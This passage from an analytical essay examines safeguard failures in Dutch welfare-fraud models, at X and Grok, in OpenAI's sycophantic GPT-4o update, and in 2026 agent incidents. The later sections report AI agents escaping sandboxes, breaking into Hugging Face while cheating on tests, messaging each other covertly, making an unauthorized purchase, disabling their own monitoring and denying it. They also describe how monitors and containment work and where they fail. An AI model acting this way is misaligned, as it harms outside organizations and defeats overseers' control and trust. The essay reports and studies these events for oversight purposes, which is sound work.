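Local governments had similar problems. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe an invasive and biased model that Rotterdam had used since 2018 to score the risk of welfare fraud. Amsterdam and Leiden once used a scorecard that counted gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors.

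The register and the impact assessments were supposed to expose such systems, but many agencies did not use them. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government organizations used or were testing 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these systems were in the register, and the organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Some of the systems were probably harmless, and registration was not yet a legal duty. But a public register can't warn people about harmful systems while agencies are free to leave them out.

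Registration has limits even when agencies take part. The Dutch Algorithm Register includes an entry for Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications. The entry contains two claims that a trial soon contradicted: that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it selects applications for investigation better than staff do.

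### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to avoid the mistakes of earlier systems. More than half of the city's investigations of welfare applications found nothing wrong, and officials hoped a model would help them investigate fewer people while finding more real errors. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city consulted outside experts, tested the model for bias and shared several versions of it with journalists.

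Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. It used a type of model that lets people inspect how it calculates scores. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and considered it fair if innocent applicants from different groups were equally likely to be investigated.

The first version, in May 2022, did not meet that standard. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found that they had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging Dutch people and women.

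Engineers then gave less weight to training examples in which non-Western applicants had made significant errors and more weight to those involving Western applicants. In internal tests, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often and was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. It was biased again, but now against Dutch people and women. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

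The training data may explain part of this. The model was trained on 3,400 people whom caseworkers had chosen for investigation, so it learned little about the many applicants who never aroused suspicion. In the trial, it had to score everyone. Chance may also have played a role. An advisory council that includes benefit recipients estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, which would be only 48 cases in the trial.

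Small numbers also limit how thoroughly anyone can test for bias. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. Dividing 1,600 applicants by nationality, gender and parenthood gives eight groups of 200 on average. If 3% of each group committed fraud, that would be six people. Dividing the groups further by 20 neighbourhoods would leave an average of ten applicants in each.

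In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000. The team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Smart Check is a warning against trusting internal tests, since its good results disappeared as soon as the city tried the model on ordinary applicants. One failed attempt doesn't prove a fair and useful model is impossible, and more data might have helped.

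Amsterdam's trial worked well as a safeguard. The city compared the model with its caseworkers before letting it replace them, and someone outside the project team had the authority to stop it. These organizational measures led the city to act on a bad test result. However, they did not help people whom caseworkers wrongly flag. The city went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

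### Whether the reforms have had enough time

Defenders of the reforms could argue that it is too early to judge them. Shepparton News reported that DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that the jobseeker system would take a long time to fix because it is complex. His department has to map and test every process that might affect someone's payment, in software that Deloitte found increasingly unstable. Better oversight should also reveal more old failures at first, just as the FAA's promise of immunity led pilots to report more near-collisions.

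The dates support part of this argument. The unlawful cancellations began 15 months before the Robodebt commission reported, and DUO's checks began years before the childcare scandal became public. These cases show that the reforms were slow to find existing faults, but they are weak evidence on whether the reforms prevent new ones. Smart Check was a newer project, and the city stopped it before it replaced anyone.

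But lack of time is a poor excuse for some of the delays, because a department can pause a penalty with one decision, even if changing how it thinks about the law may take years. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan promises that the paused powers will return only when he is satisfied that the system works lawfully. DEWR could have applied the same condition in March 2024, when it received the draft advice.

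The resumed cancellations offer a better test, because DEWR has redesigned the process with the lessons of both failures in mind. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that agencies made more than 80,000 cancellations a year under these rules before the pause. An independent reviewer could check whether a random sample of 300 complied with the law. By the rule of three, even if the reviewer found no unlawful decisions, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 800 unlawful cancellations a year at the old volume. The reviewer would need about 3,000 cases with no unlawful decisions to lower that limit to 80.

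## Cuts to safety teams and the incidents that followed

Australia and the Netherlands added oversight after their scandals, but several technology companies have cut the staff who look for harm. If organizational measures prevent failures, removing them should make failures more common.

The best-documented cut was at Twitter, which Elon Musk bought on 27 October 2022 and renamed X. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, obtained staffing figures from the company. X had 279 safety engineers at the takeover and 55 in May 2023, a cut of 80%, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age. Its trust and safety staff worldwide fell by a third.

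Other companies cut smaller teams. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last seven or so members of its ethics and society team, which had once had about 30. Meta split up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to generative AI products. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems, in May 2024, and its AGI Readiness team that October. Researchers could count hateful posts at X, but there is no count of incidents before and after any of these other cuts.

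### Hate speech on X

In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) sampled English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023. They collected posts containing slurs from random five-minute periods each day, then used Google's Perspective software to keep the toxic ones and discard sexual content. They read 100 of the remaining posts and found that 91 were clearly hateful.

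Hateful posts averaged an estimated 2,179 a week before the purchase and 3,246 after it, a rise of about 50%. A comparison sample of posts containing common English words grew by only 8%, so hateful posts rose by about 38% relative to ordinary ones. Posts with transphobic slurs increased most, from 115 a week to 418. The overall rise was still 44% without the worst week, which coincided with a controversy over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, but the paper gives conflicting figures for likes on ordinary posts, so it is unclear how unusual that was.

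This is a before-and-after comparison, and a great deal changed at X besides the number of staff:

- Musk had promised looser moderation, and hate speech began to rise just before he took over, when the old staff were still there.
- X reinstated more than 6,100 banned accounts in Australia alone, although it had suspended fewer than 200 of them for hateful conduct.
- In April 2023, X deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. Even a full team of moderators would then have had less reason to remove transphobic posts.
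- Many users left for other platforms, and the United States held midterm elections soon after the purchase.

Hickey and colleagues therefore do not claim to know the cause. The early rise shows that the cuts can't explain the whole increase. But hate speech remained high for at least seven months, and a larger safety team might have brought it down sooner.

### Grok's three failures in five months

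Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok, a chatbot that people can use on X or separately. Unlike X, xAI had never had a large safety team to cut. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that the team had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The figure for xAI comes from two unnamed people. Herald Business, citing The Information, reports that the team had about six people at the end of that year and has had fewer since.

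| Failure | Fix | Time to the next failure | What the next failure had in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: Grok ignores sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump | xAI restored the prompt | About 11 weeks | The same fault: an unapproved change to the prompt |
| May 2025: Grok brings up "white genocide" in unrelated answers | xAI restored the prompt and promised reviews, published prompts and round-the-clock monitoring | About 8 weeks | The same hazard, apparently from a different fault |
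| July 2025: antisemitic posts | xAI removed old code and rebuilt the system around it | About 25 weeks | A different hazard, possibly with the same organizational weakness |
| December 2025 and January 2026: sexualized images of real people, including children | xAI and X restricted who could make such images, and where | No clear break | The same hazard continued |

The first two failures involved Grok's **system prompt**, the written instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Changing one sentence in it can alter millions of replies without retraining the model.

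In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025). xAI removed the instruction after users, who could read the prompt, noticed it.

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, even when users asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog. xAI called the change unauthorized and said it had bypassed the company's review process, according to Neowin (2025). So one person could still change the live prompt without approval, the same procedural fault as before.

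xAI then promised three controls: stricter reviews, publication of its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Publishing the prompts allows outsiders to find a bad instruction, as they did in February, but it doesn't reveal everything that shapes a chatbot's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed.

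Late on 7 July, xAI released an update that reactivated old instructions for Grok, including that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

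By xAI's account, the hazard was the same as before but the fault was different, because the instructions came in through a software update and nobody had bypassed a review. Stricter control of the prompt might not have stopped them. The monitoring team should have helped regardless of the cause, but the failure lasted 16 hours, which is a long time for a team that was supposed to watch all night. This was the third such failure in five months. xAI called it an isolated incident and blamed the prompt rather than the model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

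xAI's explanation may also be incomplete. The company had rewritten Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, just before the antisemitic posts, as Czopek (2025) reports for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. If that rewrite contributed, the problem was partly what xAI chose to approve, and controls against unauthorized changes would not have caught it.

In July 2025, a group of US lawmakers asked xAI which of the checks it had promised in May were in place, and whether its tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs (Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025)). xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, that month without the safety report that leading developers usually publish. The company said it had tested the model internally but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025).

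### Sexualized images of real people

One person who worked with Grok's image generator told the Washington Post that users had often asked it to "undress" people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views. Failures therefore continued during the 25 weeks between the July failure and the scandal over these images.

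X's safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's filters could miss newly generated child abuse material because they worked mainly by comparing images with a database of known ones.

In early December, three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving xAI. The same month, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could use them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

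Grok's messages were not evidence that anyone had fixed the problem. Prompted by a user, it apologized for an image of two young girls and wrote that xAI was reviewing the matter, but xAI itself had not commented, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). Ashley St. Clair, who sued over images of herself, said Grok promised to stop making them and then made more explicit ones (PBS).

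The companies first limited image generation to paying users. In January they said they would block images of real people in revealing clothing wherever such images are illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that US users could still make these images in the Grok app. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images when users said the people in them had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

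This failure had a different technical cause from the earlier ones. xAI had decided to make sexual content and had released a powerful editing tool without adequate limits, whereas nobody had inserted a bad instruction. It was arguably still a repeat by the organization, because in both July and December xAI released a change to a very large audience without finding or heeding an obvious danger.

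### What regulators have done

California's attorney general, the European Commission and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened investigations in January 2026. By October, Ofcom had gathered extensive evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law, but it had not issued a provisional finding (Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*). Ofcom had the power to examine how images spread on X, but not how people created them in the separate Grok service.

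Informal pressure worked faster. After Ofcom contacted xAI, the company blocked images of real people in revealing clothing on the separate service in January. It later stopped people in Britain from using Grok's image tools for pornography and barred its companion chatbots from sexually explicit conversations with them. Ofcom obtained these model fixes or operating restrictions without a formal ruling, though xAI could loosen them if Ofcom stopped checking.

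The European investigation also appeared undecided in early December 2026. Large platforms in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year. X had filed three of these assessments, none of which covered Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week, but Vergnolle questions the value of new rules when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones.

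### OpenAI's overly flattering update

OpenAI also had a failure in April 2025, although it had far more people available to prevent one. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced their anger and doubts, which researchers call **sycophancy**.

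OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the chatbot came to flatter users. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

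OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive numbers, and they released the update.

OpenAI saw the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Grok went offline much sooner after its July update, but its praise for Hitler was easier to notice than the excessive flattery from OpenAI's model.

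The rollback removed the fault by withdrawing the model that contained it. OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and users like the model. It added tests for sycophancy and planned to try some updates on volunteers first. xAI's promises after May concerned who could change the prompt and how quickly staff would notice a bad answer. OpenAI's new rule goes further because it also covers changes that the company itself wants to make.

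It is harder to say whether the new rule works. If later versions flatter users less, the reason could be better training, better tests or stricter managers. The clearest evidence would be an update that users liked in trials but OpenAI held back because its testers objected.

### Why headcount is a poor measure

The GPT-4o case is a good argument against explaining these incidents by staffing alone. Some of OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong, and adding more testers would not have helped if managers still favored the metrics over the testers' judgment. Similarly, at X, the remaining safety staff warned about sexual images and management went ahead anyway.

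Headcount also doesn't measure what safety staff work on. xAI's small safety team was responsible for dangers such as users building cyberweapons, so doubling it might not have stopped the undressing. Meta and OpenAI said much of their dissolved teams' work would continue elsewhere in the company, and Anthropic moved staff to security work in 2026. Faster work isn't necessarily better either. In its first quarterly report to Ofcom, X met its commitment to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, but Ofcom still doubted that X was removing enough illegal material.

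Safety staff cuts and incidents may also share a cause. An owner who wants fewer limits on content will probably both employ fewer safety staff and release riskier products, so cuts and incidents would tend to occur together even if the staff made no difference. Musk pressed xAI to increase the time people spent with Grok, and the company loosened its limits on sexual material during that push.

Safety work still needs enough staff to build filters for newly generated images and respond to warnings from other teams. X's staff could not work out whom to contact, a problem that a larger and better organized team might have solved. The evidence from X, xAI and OpenAI fits the view that safety staff need authority over releases, but three companies are too few to show how much each additional person helps.

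Companies could tell the two explanations apart by recording every internal warning and what happened to it. If staff raise fewer warnings about comparable products after a cut, the company is probably missing problems it used to find. If they raise as many as before but managers act on fewer of them, the staff have lost influence. Analysts would also need the number of incidents per million posts or image requests, measured by outside tests rather than by the company's own staff.

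Comparing language groups within one company would be fairer than comparing companies. Suppose a platform cuts its Spanish-speaking moderators by 80% and keeps all its Japanese-speaking ones. If hate speech then rises by 60% in Spanish and 40% in Japanese, staffing might account for the extra 20 percentage points, because the platform's owner and rules are the same for both languages. Hickey and colleagues studied only English, which makes up 31% of posts on X. Regulators could demand staffing figures by language, as eSafety did for the company as a whole, but researchers would also need access to the posts, which X cut off during the study.

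## AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got past barriers meant to keep them offline, and agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organizations' computers without permission. In the earlier cases, software had failed but had not worked against its controls. A shortage of safety staff may have contributed to Grok's failures at xAI, but it is a less likely explanation at OpenAI, where similar teams had dozens of people.

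Most of these agents were being trained or tested. Developers test how well a model can break into computers so they know what safeguards it will need. During these tests, they reduce its usual safeguards to see its full ability. A **sandbox**, an isolated computing environment, should keep the model away from real systems.

### A warning that did not reach the right people

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human directing them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere.

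In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet against the rules. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, the company opened a security incident. The security team removed the access it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. But the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message exchange or understand its significance. By 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild, agents were online again through the same service.

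The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The July repair resembles the quick fixes that Marais and Leveson warn about. It removed the visible symptom, the outage, but the hazard returned within days. A better reporting line might have given OpenAI a reason to keep the tests off until it understood what the agents were doing.

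### Anthropic's badly configured tests

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, while the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident from a test in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access.

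Anthropic had relied largely on one defence, configuring the test environment correctly. It had already begun a company-wide security effort in April and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but that effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

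The earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. His office wrote that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account of what prompted the review supports this criticism. OpenAI's disclosure therefore helped Anthropic, a competitor, find failures it had missed, and an earlier disclosure might have helped sooner.

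### What the companies changed

Most of the remedies left the models alone:

| Remedy | What the companies did in 2026 | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Staff moved to security | Anthropic moved about 150 engineers from April, before anyone had found the incidents | Organizational measure |
| Internal use paused | OpenAI stopped using a model built for long tasks, then restored limited access (reported 20 July) | Operating restriction |
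| Training paused | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (reported 18 August), kept its largest run on hold until 28 August, and paused again from 20 September to 1 October. Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks (reported 31 August) | Operating restriction |
| External tests halted | Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and had resumed them by 31 August under new rules | Operating restriction |
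| More monitoring | Both companies expanded it in August | Partly technical, partly organizational |
| Outside evaluators | Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August and on OpenAI's internal controls on 22 October | Organizational measure |
| Release shelved | OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | Organizational measure |
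| Safety cases | OpenAI published guidelines on 28 September | Organizational measure |
| Training for better behaviour | OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to stay within its instructions (reported 1 September) | Model fix |

Anthropic and OpenAI have set up their new monitoring differently. Anthropic's software blocks any action that looks like an attempt to leave the test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, the most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted for days, so a pause within an hour could have cut it short, but a much faster agent might finish before anyone stopped it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

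Anthropic also asked outside testers to check before each test that the sandbox is sealed, that the task can be solved and that the instructions state which systems are off limits. It wants the instructions to give a rule such as "You should not access the internet" rather than claim that there is no internet connection, because that claim can turn out to be false. These precautions take little effort, and most of them would have been available before April.

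OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows an evaluation working as a remedy. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission. OpenAI had promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch after its overly flattering update in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision normal because the model would not have been good for users. It is still good evidence that OpenAI can keep its promise, though blocking a model that customers loved would be a harder test.

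### Whether the failures came back

Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters in August that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again" (Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*). Less than five weeks later, on 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent queries to a public chatbot.

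The hazard had therefore recurred, since an agent that should have been offline had again gone online. From what OpenAI has published, the fault was different and the consequences were far smaller. This is roughly how layers of protection should work, with one able to fail without a disaster. But OpenAI had said in August that it was designing its network controls so that no single compromised system would give access to the internet. A configuration error that let an agent out suggests the company had not yet reached that goal.

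OpenAI then had teams of its own AI agents attack its defences before training resumed. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI reported finding no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. The exercise is better evidence about the controls than the September incident, because the agents searched for gaps systematically. It suggests that by September OpenAI was better at noticing an escape than at preventing one. Even a clean result would not have proved the system secure, since OpenAI had tested its defences during the August pause and still missed the September gap.

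Counting incidents is a poor way to judge the new controls. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents, mostly from May and June but identified or published months later. In one, an agent made a purchase on 26 June with a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI found out in September. The new controls would look useless if incidents were counted by publication date and very effective if they were counted by event date, though some failures from the autumn may not be known yet.

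OpenAI was also searching much harder than before. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that by early October the company was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity. It still considered Hugging Face the most severe case. If a company doubles its agent runs and detects 80% of escapes instead of 20%, recorded escapes will rise eightfold even if each run is as risky as before. OpenAI has not published its number of agent runs, so outsiders can't calculate a rate for either period. The two pauses also reduced exposure.

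The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents from early October, after the restart, in which agents weakened safety monitoring while doing routine programming work. One of the agents then denied it. The agents did not enter anyone else's systems, so the incidents did not repeat the July hazard, but they matter because OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch whatever its barriers miss.

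There is also some evidence of a repeat by the organization. OpenAI resumed testing in July before it understood what its agents were doing, and it restarted its largest training run 23 days before the September incident. Like Waymo, it may have resumed work after fixing only the problem it had just seen. However, OpenAI had spent weeks on repairs by late August, compared with three days in July, and there is no public evidence that the September agent came from the restarted run.

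### Safety cases for training

Pauses give a company time to work on its defences, but someone still has to decide when it is safe to resume. OpenAI has proposed basing that decision on a **safety case**, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

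The claim in a safety case might be that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. The argument could have three parts:

1. The agents have no route to the internet. The evidence would be a check of the configuration and the results of attempts to break out.
2. If an agent finds a route anyway, monitoring will stop it before it does serious damage. The company would plant escape attempts and measure how many the monitors catch, and how quickly.
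3. If monitoring fails too, the model is unlikely to attack anyone. Here, the evidence would come from tests that give the model an opportunity to cheat.

Writing the argument down shows what would disprove it. The September incident contradicts the first part, and the October incidents cast doubt on the second. They also suggest that the layers are not independent. If three independent layers each fail one time in 100, all three fail one time in a million. But if an agent that gets past the first layer can always switch off the second, the chance that all three fail rises to one in 10,000.

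OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In this stage of training, a model gets rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and thinks it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Training also changes the model during the run, so the safety case must cover a model that doesn't exist yet.

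The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The two October incidents seem to have happened while agents did ordinary internal work, so a safety case for training would not have covered them.

It also matters who judges the argument. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)). The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both belong to OpenAI, so they have a conflict of interest like that of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood, which are more independent, found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of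 their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### The argument that good management can contain AI agents

Supporters of containment can argue as follows:

1. Some organizations carry out very dangerous work for years with few serious accidents.
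2. Their people and equipment still fail, but they have several layers of protection, encourage staff to report mistakes and let them stop the work.
3. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic lacked important parts of these arrangements.
4. Adding the missing parts should therefore prevent many failures, even if the models remain imperfect.

The first two premises come from research on high-reliability organizations, which began in the 1980s with studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can call off a landing if the deck looks unsafe. Leveson reaches a similar practical conclusion by treating safety as control of the whole system, including its managers and regulators. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect people can keep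 control of AI with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and tight limits on what a system may access.

The companies' own accounts support the third premise. Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence, and OpenAI did not connect a warning in May with an incident in July. On the fourth premise, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident if they had been switched on. Like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, this result comes from the company's own test of a known event.

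The comparison with aircraft carriers is weaker. Their crews practise the same manoeuvres thousands of times, and a new type of aircraft arrives only every few years. OpenAI was preparing to replace GPT-6 Astra within weeks of releasing it, so the work may change too quickly for staff to learn what normal behaviour looks like. The companies could slow down, but that is harder for managers than adding another monitor.

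### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any management could make certain technologies safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he reasoned roughly like this:

1. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.
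3. A system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run it. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity.

He also thought managers of such systems face contradictory demands, because tight coupling requires strict central control while unexpected interactions require people on the spot to use their own judgement.

OpenAI's July incident has some of these features. Many tests depended on one internal service, which let agents with different tasks share what they had found. No test would have looked especially dangerous by itself.

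Tight coupling is partly a design choice. OpenAI can separate its tests from each other, remove shared services and disconnect training from the internet. By November it had adopted a policy of no live internet access during frontier training. A company can also pause a computer more easily than a chemical plant can stop a reaction halfway. Tight coupling is harder to avoid after training, because customers want agents that can use websites and other programs. OpenAI acknowledges that it relies more on a model's own behaviour once the model has wider access.

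### A hazard that adapts

Another objection concerns the agents themselves. A corrosive chemical may find a weak seal, but it doesn't try a different valve when a worker fixes the seal. Capable agents do something close to this. In July, they kept trying when tasks seemed impossible, and they passed successful methods to one another. The objection can be put in three steps:

1. Layers of protection work best when failures are random and independent.
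2. A capable agent can search for gaps, and a more capable one will find more of them.
3. Any fixed set of controls will therefore become weaker as models improve.

With enough attempts, agents are likely to find even a rare gap. If one attempt in 1,000 finds a gap, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 5,000 attempts have a chance of over 99%. If the agent that finds a gap can share it, other agents don't need to search for it.

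A weak control can let one failure through and also make the next attempt more likely if training rewards the behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, suggested in a September essay that OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat because graders rewarded cheating they failed to notice. OpenAI's own investigation partly supports him. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training reinforced the behaviour.

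Defenders of containment can reply that security engineers have always faced opponents who adapt. Banks stay open even though thieves learn new methods, and AI companies have advantages that banks lack. They can read much of an agent's reasoning, rerun the events that led to a failure and switch off every copy they control. They can also use their latest models to attack their own defences, so the defences improve along with the models.

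This is a good reply for present systems, but it depends on whether people can understand what the agents are doing. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Automated checkers are already sometimes unreliable. When an agent downloaded hospital data without authorization, the model that graded its work did not consistently flag the breach.

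### Better-aligned models, or a halt

Critics of containment conclude that the model itself must be **aligned**, meaning it behaves as people intend even when it could get away with doing otherwise. OpenAI partly agrees, and says its monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable.

Some evidence suggests that training can help. OpenAI gave two models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests. If there were 300, Astra's result would still be consistent, by the rule of three, with a true rate as high as 1%, or 1,000 attempts in 100,000 comparable runs.

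To test the effect of bad training, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports fixing the model, but a model fix can also depend on management. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The company froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using.

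Alignment is also hard to verify, and a new model can easily lose it. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than the model it was meant to replace, so an improvement in one version may not carry over to the next. A company that relied on alignment alone would have no protection if its tests missed such a decline.

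Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, go further. According to InfoCom, they believe even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. In December, they proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, and companies could raise those limits as safety methods improve. If they are right, containment and alignment are not enough, and developers would at some point have to stop making their systems more capable.

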